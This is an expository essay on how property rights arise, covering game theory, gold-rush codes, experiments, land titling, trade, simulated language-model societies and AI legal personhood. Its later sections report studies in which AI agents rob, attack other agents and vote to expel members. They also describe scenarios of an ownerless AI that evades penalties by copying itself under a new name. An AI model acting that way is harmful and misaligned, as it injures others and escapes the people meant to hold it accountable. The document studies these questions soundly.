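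As with the tree between the two orchards, avoiding fights is a reason to have some rule, but not a reason to favour the holder. In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018) simulated agents that learned from experience and met at random. The agents settled on the rule favouring the holder and the reverse rule about equally often. Maynard Smith mentioned a group-living spider in 1982 that appears to follow the reverse rule, according to the University of Helsinki lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011). People do something similar when a host gives a guest the best chair.

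Small differences may favour the holder. A bird that already knows a territory may have more to lose by leaving it than a stranger has to gain. Suppose the territory is worth 5 to the holder and 3 to the intruder, in a population that ignores the difference and fights 40 per cent of the time. A newcomer that fights only as the holder averages 1.45, against 1.2 for the rest, while one that fights only as the intruder averages 0.95. Only the holder's rule can therefore spread from this starting point. Maynard Smith and Parker proved a similar result for contests in which the more patient animal wins. But the reverse rule remains stable in a population that already follows it, even with these unequal values.

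The reverse rule also has a disadvantage that appears only when contests are repeated. Krier points out that animals following it would keep taking and losing territories, and would have no time to breed. Among people, it would remove the incentive to work that Locke, Hume and Bentham emphasised. The case for favouring the holder is therefore weaker for things that nobody has to make or look after.

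### From territories to driftwood

In *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986), Sugden asked whether Hume could have been right that property began as a convention. His chapter *Property* (reissued in 2005) considers people who care only for their own interests and have no formal law. He measured success by how far people get what they want rather than by how many offspring they have, and he replaced natural selection with learning and imitation. Maynard Smith seems to have had doubts about adapting biological theory in this way. Krier reports that he found "utility" artificial compared with biological fitness and questioned whether people always behave rationally.

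Sugden defined a convention as any evolutionarily stable equilibrium in a game with at least two such equilibria. Grimalda (2001), in *A Survey on the Nature, Reasons for Compliance and Emergence*, contrasts this with David Lewis's narrower 1969 definition, which requires that the parties' interests largely coincide. A driver who keeps left wants everyone else to keep left, but Ben, when he gives way to Anna, would be happier if she did not defend her apples. Property is therefore a convention by Sugden's definition but not by Lewis's, and it can be stable even though one side would often prefer the other to break it.

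Almost any visible difference could settle a dispute. The apples could go to whoever is hungrier or louder, so Sugden had to explain why people would choose possession. Like Hume, he thought that people deciding who gets a thing naturally notice who already has some connection with it. Possession is also hard to fake, unlike hunger. Krier adds two more reasons from Sugden's book. A possessor has usually put in some effort, which people tend to respect, and humans may share an inborn sense of territory with other animals.

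Sugden's *Spontaneous Order* (1989) describes a rule that villagers on the Yorkshire coast used to follow after storms. No statute laid it down, and no official enforced it. Whoever was first onto a stretch of shore after high tide could gather driftwood there without interference. If he piled it above the tide line and put two stones on top, it was his to collect later. If he left it for two more high tides, he lost it. The stones let him own wood that he was not holding or watching, and the time limit stopped him from reserving more than he could carry away.

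### Why people resent a breach

If a man takes wood that someone else has marked with stones, his neighbours will think he has wronged somebody, not just misjudged his own interests. Sugden (2005) argues in *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* that a rule is likely to acquire this moral force if almost everyone in the community follows it and anyone who follows it has an interest in the people he deals with following it too. When somebody breaks such a rule, the victim loses something he had counted on and resents it. Others who follow the rule can imagine being in the victim's place, and most people dislike being the object of such resentment.

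The figures fit the second condition with one exception. A person who follows the holder's rule averages 2 against others who follow it and −1.5 against a Hawk, so he has reason to resent Hawks. He would average 3 against a Dove, who breaks the rule by not defending his own goods, but he has no reason to resent a breach that benefits him.

These conditions do not require the rule to be fair or even sensible. If the villagers had grown up with the reverse rule, they would presumably think a man greedy for refusing to hand over his driftwood. Sugden accepts such consequences because, as Grimalda explains, he is describing how people come to think they ought to behave, not telling them how to behave. Verbeek (2010) goes further in *Conventions, Norms and Law*, arguing that the expectations people form about one another under a convention give them real reasons to follow it, and that feelings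 such as resentment and indignation help explain the force of social norms.

Sugden used the same distinction to defend Hume against the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf, who holds that a theory of justice fails if it denies all of justice's benefits to people who cannot contribute. Sugden (2019), in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, replies that Hume's *Treatise* was a work of psychology, meant to explain why people feel bound by rules of property and promising, which have no obvious basis in natural sympathy. Hume thought duties to children and the destitute needed no such explanation, because kindness already leads people to feel them. They are not lesser duties, and Sugden notes that English parishes of Hume's day had to support the destitute out of local taxes.

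This answers the charge that Hume's theory leaves helpless people with no moral claims. It helps a destitute man less if nobody in his parish feels kindly towards him, because on this view the duty consists only of such feelings.

### Lines that people will defend

In 1982 Britain fought Argentina over the Falkland Islands, at a cost far greater than the islands seemed to be worth. Argentina did not accept the British claim, and no court could have enforced it. Friedman uses this case in *A Positive Account of Property Rights* (1994) to introduce a kind of right that depends on neither morality nor law. In a later restatement, Cato Unbound's *A Positive Account of Rights* (2010), he defines such a right by its effect on others: a person has a positive right not to be killed if the consequences for the killer would make the killing unlikely. He argues that Britain was rational to fight because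 giving up the islands would have invited attacks on more valuable territory.

Friedman explained where people draw such lines by using focal points, an idea the American economist Thomas Schelling had introduced in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose two people see the numbers 2, 5, 9, 25, 69, 73, 82, 96, 100, 126 and 150, and will win a prize if they separately pick the same one. Two mathematicians will probably pick 2, the only even prime. Most other people will pick 100. The right answer is whichever number stands out to both players, which depends on how they are used to sorting numbers.

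Two people dividing a dollar face a similar problem even though they can talk. Each gains by claiming that he won't accept less than 90 cents, so neither believes the other. Each has to guess what the other will really settle for, and an even split stands out.

Friedman applies this to two farmers of roughly equal strength who have no government and whose fields are separated by a stream, which is an obvious boundary. If the slightly stronger farmer also demands a small tribute, the other can credibly refuse, even though he would lose more by fighting than by giving in. Once he agrees to give one sack of grain, there is no obvious point at which the demands will stop. Friedman's theory helps explain why boundaries usually survive small changes in strength, since the parties would have to find another line that both could recognise. Buchanan's theory implies instead that the terms will shift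 whenever one side gets stronger.

An agreement can also create a new focal point. Suppose Anna offers Ben a bushel of apples to cut down a tree that shades her orchard. He cuts it down, but she refuses to pay. Ben is no stronger than before, but his threat to damage her orchard is now more believable, because both know what she owes and what would end the quarrel. Friedman argues that words change what each side expects the other to fight over, in reply to Hobbes, who thought that mere words could not bind people in the state of nature.

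When the time comes, Ben may still find that taking revenge would leave him worse off than losing a bushel of apples. Friedman answers with an argument from the economist Robert Frank. People who are known not to back down seldom face such demands, and since humans are not very good at pretending to be tough, they may be better off being tough. Like Gauthier's case for honesty, this argument relies on people's imperfect ability to read character. It also has a similar weakness, because bullies can acquire a reputation for toughness too. Ben differs from a bully because he is defending a line that Anna also recognises.

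Friedman concludes that civil order as a whole is "an elaborate Schelling point". A man will go quietly with a policeman who arrests him for a crime he did not commit, but he will fight the same policeman if he tries to rob his house. The man knows that everyone else treats the arrest, but not the robbery, as within the rules.

Rules that arise this way between pairs of people need not be good for everyone. Friedman takes an example from the legal scholar Robert Ellickson's work on nineteenth-century whalers. Any two captains could gain by agreeing who should keep a whale that one ship had harpooned and another brought in, and such rules did develop. A limit on the total catch would have helped only if nearly all captains observed it. None appeared, and the whalers hunted one species after another almost to extinction.

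### What latecomers get

A convention can be stable but unjust, and the people most likely to complain are those who arrived late. The Hawk–Dove model assumes that everyone is the holder half the time, which hides this problem. Suppose Ben is the holder in only one contest out of ten. He averages 0.4 under the holder's rule, less than the 1.2 he would get in the mixed population with no rule. Anyone who is the holder in fewer than 30 per cent of his contests is worse off with the rule than without it. Yet Ben still does best to follow it, because fighting a holder gives him −3 and yielding gives him 0. Universal compliance therefore does not establish Hume's claim that every individual gains from stable possession.

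Ben may stop complying if he has little to lose. If he is so near starvation that an injury would set him back only 3, fighting a holder gives him an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 3. That is an average gain of 0.5, while yielding gives him nothing. Owners who want to keep their goods may do better to give him something, as the good producer did for the poor one in Buchanan's example. This gives some protection to latecomers who are dangerous to owners, but none to those who aren't.

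The rule also breaks down when the prize becomes too valuable. If the prize were worth 12 and an injury still subtracted 10, an intruder who fought would average 1, so even a healthy one would fight. Krier points out that rising values destroy property rights in this Hawk–Dove model, whereas in Demsetz's theory they lead people to create them. Krier's combination of the two theories avoids the conflict if courts come to protect things that people would otherwise fight over. Hume had similarly suggested that people could manage without government while their possessions were few and of little value.

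Friedman's theory sets out to explain why people respect property titles, but he does not claim that the resulting holdings are just. He observes that almost every piece of land has probably been stolen at least once, and that billions of people respect titles to it anyway. Justifying those titles requires a further argument. Lindsay (2021), in *A Defense of Humean Property Theory*, accepts that property rights do not rest on moral claims that existed before the institution. He starts from simple conventions and argues that people can justify more complex institutions against a background of settled property. This allows for reform but gives existing owners an advantage, since any change has to start from what they hold.

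One person can do little to change a bad convention. If he follows the holder's rule while everyone else follows the reverse rule, he averages −0.5 while they average 2, even if his rule would be better for everyone in the long run. A legislature can sometimes change everybody's expectations at once. Friedman suggests that new laws partly enforce themselves this way, since people who learn that they now own the water in their stretch of a river will start to treat polluting it as an attack.

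### When the parties see different things

All these models depend on a difference between the parties that both can see. Maynard Smith and Parker found that animals with imperfect information will sometimes fight even when they follow a stable rule. If both believe they were first, each defends the prize and gets −3. If that happens in more than 16 per cent of contests, they average less than the 1.2 they would get with no rule.

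People can reduce such mistakes with marks like the two stones on the driftwood. Krier, following the economist Samuel Bowles, suggests that ploughing and planting could have marked a farmer's land in the same way, so that people respected it while he was away. But a mark works only if people know what it means. Friedman expects violence to be especially likely where different cultures meet, because the two sides may not notice the same boundaries. A settler who looks for fences and ploughed soil can walk through a family's hunting territory without realizing that it belongs to anyone.

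Many modern rights leave no visible trace. If Anna's will gives her nephew the orchard after her sister's death, nobody could tell by looking at the trees. Krier thinks that conventions could have produced the basic rights to use a thing, keep others off it and transfer it, but not the finer distinctions of a modern legal system, because conventions have to be crude to work. *Much of the “Economics of Property Rights” Devalues Property and Legal Rights* objects more broadly to economic theories that focus on who controls a resource, arguing that control is only possession and that property also involves rights that the law sanctions.

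Friedman would answer that the law cannot be the whole explanation, since something must also lead police and judges to do their jobs. His example is medieval Iceland, which had courts but no executive to carry out their judgments. A man who won his case had to enforce the judgment himself, with help from relatives and allies. A man who lost might no longer feel obliged to pursue his claim, so the ruling could still end a feud.

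## Tests of the claim in the field, the laboratory and simulation (1977–2026)

Unlike medieval Iceland, which had courts, the California gold fields of 1848 had no working law about who could dig where. The military governor had abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mining rights without replacing them. His soldiers, who earned $7 a month, were deserting to look for gold. Umbeck (1977), in *The California Gold Rush*, used these conditions to test a theory close to Demsetz's. Other researchers have since tested functional claims by studying land reforms, paid volunteers, voters and groups of language models.

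### Gold claims and stray cattle

Umbeck expected miners to divide the land only once it was scarce enough to justify the effort. By the end of 1848, between 5,000 and 10,000 people had gone to the mines, and the known gold fields covered more than 10,000 square miles. Umbeck found no agreement from that year that gave individual miners their own plots. Small groups instead shared a "cradle", a rocking box that washed gold out of the dirt, and split what it caught. Whoever found a large nugget kept it, probably because he could easily have hidden it.

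In 1849 nearly 40,000 people landed at San Francisco. Miners began holding meetings where they marked out individual claims, such as plots thirty feet square around Nevada City. Umbeck collected nearly 200 of the codes from these meetings, and miners had decided the terms of every one by majority vote. A miner usually lost his claim if he stopped working it.

The miners' rules appeared soon after the crowding, so their timing supports Demsetz better than the history of the Montagnais does. But this is a single case, and the miners had grown up with property. They could set it up without a state because they already understood it, so the case is weak evidence of how people first came to have it. Individual claims also cannot explain the early peace, because nobody yet had a plot of his own in 1848. Observers reported little violence that year, although nearly every miner carried a gun. Umbeck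 argues that miners were better off moving to a new spot than fighting over an old one.

When land did run short, the terms of the mining codes followed the balance of power, as Buchanan's theory would predict. On one river bar, newcomers without claims came to outnumber the holders, called a meeting and voted to cut every claim to forty feet, which the holders had to accept. Umbeck observed that if miners were about equally capable of violence, the majority would have won a fight anyway. The codes did not protect Native Californians, who had no say in them. Settlers and militias killed thousands of them over the next two decades.

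Economic historians disagree about how secure the claims were. *Order Without Law?* (Clay and Wright 2004) argues that the codes dealt as much with the rights of claim-jumpers as with those of holders, and that this led to constant insecurity and litigation. *Gold Rush Legacy* (Clay and Wright 2011) adds that jumping became the most common way to acquire a claim, because the rules often favoured whoever would put the ground to use sooner. *Gold Rushes Are All the Same* (McDowell 2024) describes the earliest claims as barely more than rights of use. Yet miners paid thousands of dollars for some claims and built ditches that took months or years to pay off, so they must have expected to keep them for a while. The codes seem to have been better at preventing violence than at making ownership secure.

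*Real Property, Spontaneous Order, and Norms in the Gold Mines* uses eyewitness accounts to explain why miners respected claims. It finds that they reasonably expected other holders to defend their rights under the local code, and that shared norms of good conduct were not needed. This fits Friedman's account of boundaries that people will defend.

Norms mattered much more in Shasta County, in northern California, where Ellickson interviewed ranchers and their neighbours in the 1980s. *Order without Law* (1991) describes a real version of Coase's rancher and farmer. On "open range", a cattle owner was generally not liable when his animals strayed onto unfenced land, while in "closed" areas he was. Coase's theory predicts that neighbours will bargain from whichever rule applies, but Ellickson found that they mostly ignored the rule. Almost everyone thought that a good neighbour controlled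 his cattle and made up for any damage, whether or not the law required it. People kept a rough mental account of favours. They hardly ever sued, and instead answered a persistent offender with complaints, then gossip, and occasionally threats against his animals.

Ellickson concluded that close-knit groups develop norms that make their members better off in everyday matters. His evidence supports the claim that people can coordinate without the state, but only for people who will keep meeting. When strangers' cars hit ranchers' cattle, the cases more often went to insurers and lawyers.

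### Property in the laboratory

In *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010) paid volunteers to produce and exchange goods in a virtual economy where anyone could take anyone else's goods at no cost. Some groups came to respect property and others did not. The successful groups organised themselves, understood what they could gain from trade, persuaded their members that avoiding theft would benefit everyone, and showed by their actions that they meant it. When the experimenters changed the rules to let people pay for private protection, results got worse on average.

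Kimbrough and colleagues took this as support for Hume's view that property is a convention. The result supports his account of how restraint spreads, since people held back once they saw that others would, but it does not show that self-interest reliably leads groups to such a convention. A related experiment, *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, found that groups with a history of unenforced property rights were worse at developing long-distance trade when the chance came, which suggests that the effects of a bad start can last.

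People may also find solutions that the experimenter has not thought of. *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* used simple software agents to predict human behaviour. The agents had matched people when property was secure, but failed to do so when people could steal without penalty. In five of six sessions, people had invented "mutual taking", in which each took the other's goods as a form of exchange. Once the researcher gave the agents this option, they adopted it and matched people again. In Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues' *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange* (2018), many volunteers first tried to take from others, who could resist at a cost to both sides. They later shifted to reciprocal giving, though the instructions had not suggested it.

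The Hawk–Dove model predicts that people will defer to whoever came first when fights are damaging. DeScioli and Wilson (2011), in *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, had volunteers control figures that could forage and fight for food worth real money. When the food lay in patches, the first person to reach a patch was more likely to win a fight there. When the food was spread evenly, damaging fights were rare and this advantage disappeared. This fits the contrast between beaver and caribou hunting among the Cree and Innu.

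The Hawk–Dove model does not explain why people favour the holder over the intruder. In *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2020), volunteers who played a Hawk–Dove game for an asset coordinated only on the rule that the holder keeps it, and coordinated best when the holder had earned possession. This suggests that people bring ideas about effort and desert into the game. They may have learned these ideas from living under property law, so the experiment cannot show whether the ideas or the law came first.

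One experiment on whaling counted against a purely functional explanation. Whalers had different rules for different prey, and many scholars thought each rule kept down the cost of hunting that kind of whale. Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues (2012), in *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property*, gave volunteers two kinds of prey and found that two different rules developed only in groups that also had members who cared about behaving well towards one another.

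### What a land title changes

Secure property is supposed to make people invest, free them from guarding what they have, and let them borrow against it. Land reforms have let researchers test these effects separately.

In 1981 about 1,800 families occupied empty land on the edge of Buenos Aires, believing it belonged to the state. The land had thirteen private owners. Under a 1984 law, the province was to buy them out and give the families titles. Eight owners accepted the offer. The other five went to court, leaving the families on their land without titles for years. Whether a family got a title therefore depended on an owner it had never dealt with, so the two groups of families should otherwise have been alike.

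The economists Sebastián Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky compared families with and without titles about two decades later in *Property Rights for the Poor* (2010). The families with titles scored 37 per cent higher on an index of housing quality, had smaller households and kept their children in school longer. They had only slightly better access to credit and did not earn more from work.

Erica Field studied a much larger reform in Peru, which gave titles to over 1.2 million urban households between 1996 and 2003. In *Entitled to Work* (2007) she compared places that the programme reached early and late, using households that already had titles to control for other changes. Families that gained titles worked more hours, moved from working at home to working outside it, and relied more on adults and less on children. In an early draft, she estimated the increase in hours at 17 per cent.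 Her explanation was that families without titles had kept someone at home to guard the house.

In a separate 2005 paper, Field found that titles raised the rate of home renovation by more than two thirds, and that families paid for most of it without borrowing. The evidence from both countries therefore gives little support to the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto's argument in *The Mystery of Capital* (2000) that titles would help the poor mainly by letting them borrow. The gain in investment is better established than the gain in work. Field's finding on work came from families who had to guard their homes, and a title cannot free up time for work in this way for families who were not guarding theirs.

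Land titles matter less where people already feel secure. A review by Steven Lawry and colleagues (2017) found much smaller gains from titling farmland in Africa than in Latin America and Asia, perhaps because African farmers often had customary rights already. In Buenos Aires, Galiani and Schargrodsky later found that some titled homes were informally held again because families had not registered a sale or an inheritance. These studies compare a weak right with a stronger one in places that already had a state. They can show how much the holder gains from security, but not whether private ownership would work better than Ostrom's well-run commons.

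### Did farming need property first?

Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi argued in 2013 that Demsetz's theory cannot explain the start of farming, because the first farmers got no more food for their work than foragers did. Farming and private property also seemed to depend on each other. A farmer whose neighbours expected to share his harvest had little reason to plant, but foragers could hardly claim roaming wild animals as private property.

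Bowles and Choi simulated small groups containing three kinds of people: some shared what they had, some kept it and fought to defend it, and some shared it and joined together to punish those who did not. Farming and private property rarely took hold, but when they did, they spread together. Crops, houses and tame animals were easy to mark off and defend, so groups of farmers who respected possession wasted less on fighting. On this account, how easily people could see and guard a thing mattered more than its value. The simulation shows that such a history is possible and fits the known dates, but it cannot show that it happened.

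Records of more recent foragers fit part of this account. *An Empirical Comparison of Territorial Ownership Models in Hunter-Gatherer Societies* finds that foragers were more likely to own territory where they lived close together, ate more fish and fought more wars. The link with war is hard to interpret, since people may claim land because they are under attack or fight because they have claimed it.

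### Trade and violence

If secure rights let people trade, trade might in turn give them a reason to keep the peace. Saumitra Jha's *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013) tested this idea in South Asian towns. Muslims in medieval ports had advantages in Indian Ocean trade that Hindus could neither copy nor seize, so both groups gained from dealing with each other. Jha found that these ports had about a fifth as many Hindu–Muslim riots as comparable towns between 1850 and 1950, long after Europeans had broken the Muslim hold on overseas trade. They still had about half as many between 1950 and 1995.

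Trade might have gone to towns that were already peaceful. Jha dealt with this by using natural harbours, whose location did not depend on how well the residents got on. The finding is good evidence about trade in which each side offers something the other cannot easily replace or steal, but it gives less reason to expect peace when one side could take over the other's business.

Jha, with Moses Shayo, also ran a randomised trial before Israel's 2015 election. They assigned more than a thousand likely voters to receive Israeli financial assets, Palestinian ones or none, and encouraged the holders to trade them for up to seven weeks. People with assets shifted towards parties that favoured the peace process, became less opposed to making concessions for peace, and became more aware of what conflict costs the economy. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the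 study of ports, but the researchers measured votes and opinions, not violence.

Research has not settled whether trade prevents war. Katherine Barbieri found in 1996 that close economic ties made military disputes more likely between 1870 and 1938. From 1997 onwards, John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that pairs of countries that depended more on trade with each other had fewer disputes. Omar Keshk and colleagues argued in 2004 that conflict reduces trade and that trade has no clear effect on conflict. Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig (2008) offered a way to reconcile some of these results. In their data, trade between two countries made war between them less likely, but trade with other countries made it more likely, because each then had less to lose by breaking with the other. Britain and Germany, for example, were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914,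 but both also traded with other countries.

### Societies of language models

Since 2023 researchers have also built small societies of agents run by language models, which are programs trained to predict text. Each agent's model receives a description of its situation and replies with an action. In Dai, Yang and colleagues' *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), nine agents running on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, could farm, trade or rob one another. An agent that gave in to a robber became his subordinate. Once all the others had submitted to one agent, robbery fell from an average of 39 per cent of actions to under 4 per cent over 85 runs, and farming rose from 48 to 74 per cent. In *MASS* (2026), a later simulation of state formation, the share of resources used for conflict fell similarly, from around 23 per cent to below 10.

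Dai and colleagues had written much of this Hobbesian story into the simulation's rules. An agent could not take back its submission or refuse a superior's demands, so power was almost bound to concentrate. The instructions also told agents that they were self-interested and that submission should bring protection. The simulation therefore cannot show that agents would choose a sovereign if they could leave him.

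*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, which tests whether agents can share a resource such as a fishery without exhausting it. Most models failed, and even the best kept the resource going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Its successors have added rulers. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), agents elected a leader who proposed a policy but could not enforce it. Groups with elected leaders survived more than twice as long as those without a leader. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) instead added a "king" who acted last and could take everything left. Groups of GPT-5 agents kept the resource going for all twelve rounds in every run without a king, but lasted fewer than four rounds on average with one.

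Voters could replace Faulkner's leader every round, while nothing restrained Borah's king. The leader's character also mattered: in one of Faulkner and colleagues' settings, groups with a permanent leader lasted an average of 5.8 of six rounds when the researchers had described the leader as group-minded, and 1.1 when the leader was competitive. Hobbes thought almost any sovereign was better than none. Borah's kings are evidence against that, at least for a sovereign who can eat the whole harvest.

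In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents write and vote on their own laws for a fishery. Each condition had forty runs.

| Fish | Government | Runs that lasted with nobody starving |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty | No laws | 52.5% |
| Plenty | Laws by majority vote | 75.0% |
| Too few for five | No laws | 0% |
| Too few for five | Laws by majority vote | 2.5% |
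| Too few for five | One agent decides | 15.0% |
| Too few for five | Majority vote, with longer reasoning | 27.5% |
| Too few for five | Majority vote, with a shared reserve | 27.5% |

Rehm made so many comparisons that the gain from laws under plenty could be due to chance. When fish were scarce, the reserve worked mostly because agents shared it out without expelling anyone, whereas longer reasoning worked because they expelled some members early enough to feed the rest. Hume thought property rules would give way in extreme want, and here too material conditions mattered more than having a vote.

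Rehm also found that agents passed expulsion laws 8 per cent of the time when the ballot named the victim and 55 per cent of the time when the law would later expel someone unnamed. The agents were more willing to approve a harsh rule when they did not know whom it would hit, whereas Rawls expected this kind of ignorance to protect the worst-off.

### What the agents have at stake

Small changes in wording can affect agents' behaviour more than the situation the words describe. When fish were scarce, Rehm's agents voted for their own removal 91 per cent of the time if a note reminded them of their duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent if it told them to follow their own interest. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put two agents with little energy in a world without food. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent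 of trials, but in only 17 per cent when the instructions called the situation a game. These percentages suggest about six trials of each kind, or five attacks against one. Two of Anthropic's Claude models never attacked either way. Hobbes derived war from people's circumstances, but some of these agents behaved differently in the same circumstances when the wording changed.

The agents may also be reproducing outcomes described in their training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, asked fourteen language models to identify a game in which other researchers had seen models develop a shared convention. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave the best move after a success, and many predicted that the whole group would converge. The models in the original study might therefore have worked out a convention together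 or repeated what their training data said about such games, and their behaviour would look the same in both cases. Hobbes's *Leviathan* and the literature on the commons are also widely available, so the same doubt applies to simulations of sovereigns and fisheries.

This doubt does not matter for some purposes, because a convention does not depend on where the parties learned it. Agents trained on human text may start with many of the same expectations as people. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 108 people in China and 24 versions of language models to divide ownership between rival claimants in 42 stories. The models agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with each other.

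People and the models differed more when the details changed. When someone made an object out of another person's material, people gave the maker 43 fewer points out of 100 if the material was gold than if it was grass, while the models gave only 21 fewer. The models also gave a later holder a larger share in stories where others recognised him as the owner, while people gave him slightly less. An agent could therefore respect ordinary property and still misjudge a case in which people would feel strongly that something had been stolen.

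An agent's incentives are much harder to study in simulation. When an agent "starves" in a simulation, the language model behind it loses nothing, because the food is a number in its instructions and the rewards that shaped its behaviour came earlier, in training. The simulations therefore cannot show whether an agent with a goal of its own would keep a bargain when breaking it would serve that goal better. They can show how a model acts when told it has something to lose, which is useful for predicting agents that people will instruct in similar words.

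*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) also asks agents privately in each round what they expect others to do and what they think others ought to do. The answers help distinguish a convention from a coincidence, but they are also text from the same model, and the researchers do not treat them as human-like mental states. A more direct test would let agents trade something that affects what they can actually do, such as computing time for a task that their training rewards them for finishing. Researchers could then keep the wording fixed, raise the gain from cheating, and see when the agents break their agreements.

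## Legal personhood for machines as a practical device (1992–2026)

A simulated agent has nothing of its own to lose when it breaks an agreement. Lawmakers can already let something without a mind own property by making it a legal person, as they do with companies, towns and universities. Since 1992 lawyers have asked whether legal personhood would also work for machines. Supporters mostly want someone or something to pay when a machine does harm. Opponents fear that personhood would protect the people who profit from the machine, or put the machine beyond human control.

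### What a company's personality does

Legal personhood for non-human entities is older than Hobbes, who allowed a bridge to hold goods through its overseer. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) report that the idea is traditionally credited to Pope Innocent IV, whose commentary of 1250 described a monastery as a *persona ficta*, or constructed person. Innocent thought a monastery's rights were different in kind from a human being's because it has no soul, but it could still keep its land as generations of monks came and went.

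A company works in much the same way. If Anna and Ben form one to press cider, the company owns the press, buys the apples and sues in its own name. When Anna dies, her nephew inherits her shares, but the company still owns the press and nobody has to sign the contracts again.

The company's debts are also separate from its owners' debts. Say the press is worth 300. If Anna owes a moneylender 200, he can take her shares but not the press, so a farmer who sells apples to the company on credit needs to check only the company's finances. If the company owes 500, its creditors can take the press but not Anna's orchard, so they lose the other 200. The legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued in 2000 that owners could protect the orchard by contract, with a clause in each of the company's loans. But the owners could hardly get every shareholder's present and future moneylenders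 to promise to leave the press alone, so the law has to protect it.

In 1844 the British Parliament let businesses acquire separate legal personality by registering, and in 1855 it added limited liability. These laws made it easier for strangers to pool their money without requiring anyone to claim that companies could think.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out, however, that when a company breaks the law, the humans who control it can suffer for it. Its shareholders also lose money if it has to pay damages. If a machine paid damages from its own property, there might be no person who felt the loss.

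### Trustees and electronic persons

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit, and whether it could claim constitutional rights. One objection to an AI trustee is that it could not compensate anyone for its mistakes. Solum replied that it could carry insurance. Another objection is that it could not use judgement in situations the trust's founder had not foreseen. He thought this depended on what the machine could do.

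Solum used a functional test to decide whether an AI could be a trustee, but something closer to a status-based test to decide whether it could have constitutional rights. Critics would say that a machine lacked a soul, consciousness, feelings or free will. He thought that if an AI behaved like a person, and cognitive science showed that similar processes produced the behaviour, people would have good reason to treat it as one.

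In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of compensating people injured by robots. They included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make the robots responsible for damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in 2020 Parliament itself stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

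Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant gave the best-known reply in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They accepted that lawmakers could make a robot a legal person with only some legal rights and duties, but they objected to the likely effects. A manufacturer could run a risky business in the name of a robot that owned very little, and anyone injured would have a claim against the robot instead of the manufacturer. Punishing the robot would achieve little, since it might not care.

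Governments have used legal personality in this way themselves. The International Tin Council, which a group of states had set up to steady the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 and owed banks and metal brokers hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the council was a separate legal person and that its creditors could not sue the member states for its debts. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) expect robot rights to resemble corporate rights more than human rights, and think they could likewise shield the makers of harmful systems.

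This objection is strong whenever a solvent owner or manufacturer is responsible for the robot. Compulsory insurance would then pay the victim without making the robot a person. The functional case for personhood therefore depends on situations in which nobody can find the owner.

### The AI that nobody owns

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies, perhaps settling disputes for people who have come to trust it. Then the AI or the world around it changes, and it causes serious harm, but the victims can find nobody to sue.

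Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, define personhood as a bundle of obligations, both those an entity owes to others (its responsibilities) and those others owe to it (its rights). They take the idea of splitting the bundle from Elinor Ostrom and Edella Schlager, who showed in 1992 that people can hold a right to use land without a right to sell it. A society could likewise let an AI make contracts and pay for damage without letting it vote. In each case, Leibo and colleagues ask which obligations would be useful and set aside the question of what the AI "really" is.

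An alternative to legal personhood is to require every AI to have a human or corporate owner, or a guardian who manages its affairs. Leibo and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. An owner may argue that he neither controlled nor foresaw what the AI did. Owners and guardians also die, and some hide behind shell companies. Legal systems that treated slaves as property faced a similar problem when a slave escaped, and responded by treating the fugitive as partly a person so that they could hold him responsible.

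Leibo and colleagues prefer maritime law as a model. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or unknown, so courts allow claims against the ship itself. Officials can arrest it, and if no owner comes to defend it, the court can sell it to pay the claim. In the same way, a court could seize an AI's funds or stop its software. Agents might have to register before they could trade, and a court could punish one by cancelling its registration.

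Penalties are difficult to enforce against an AI because, unlike a bankrupt person, an AI that lost its registration could copy itself and apply again under another name. Leibo and colleagues suggest recording which agent created which, and putting the descendants of a punished agent on probation. They also describe a system in which each agent would need a supervisor and an organisation willing to share its penalties. Both schemes depend on language-model providers refusing service to unregistered agents. An agent that ran on a freely downloadable model could avoid that check.

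The comparison with ships may also be weaker than it seems. Alexander, Simon and Pinard deny in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) that suing a ship makes it a person. The US Supreme Court decided *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* in 1828, but nobody thought the wine was responsible for anything. Suing a thing lets a court decide who gets it when its owner is absent or unknown.

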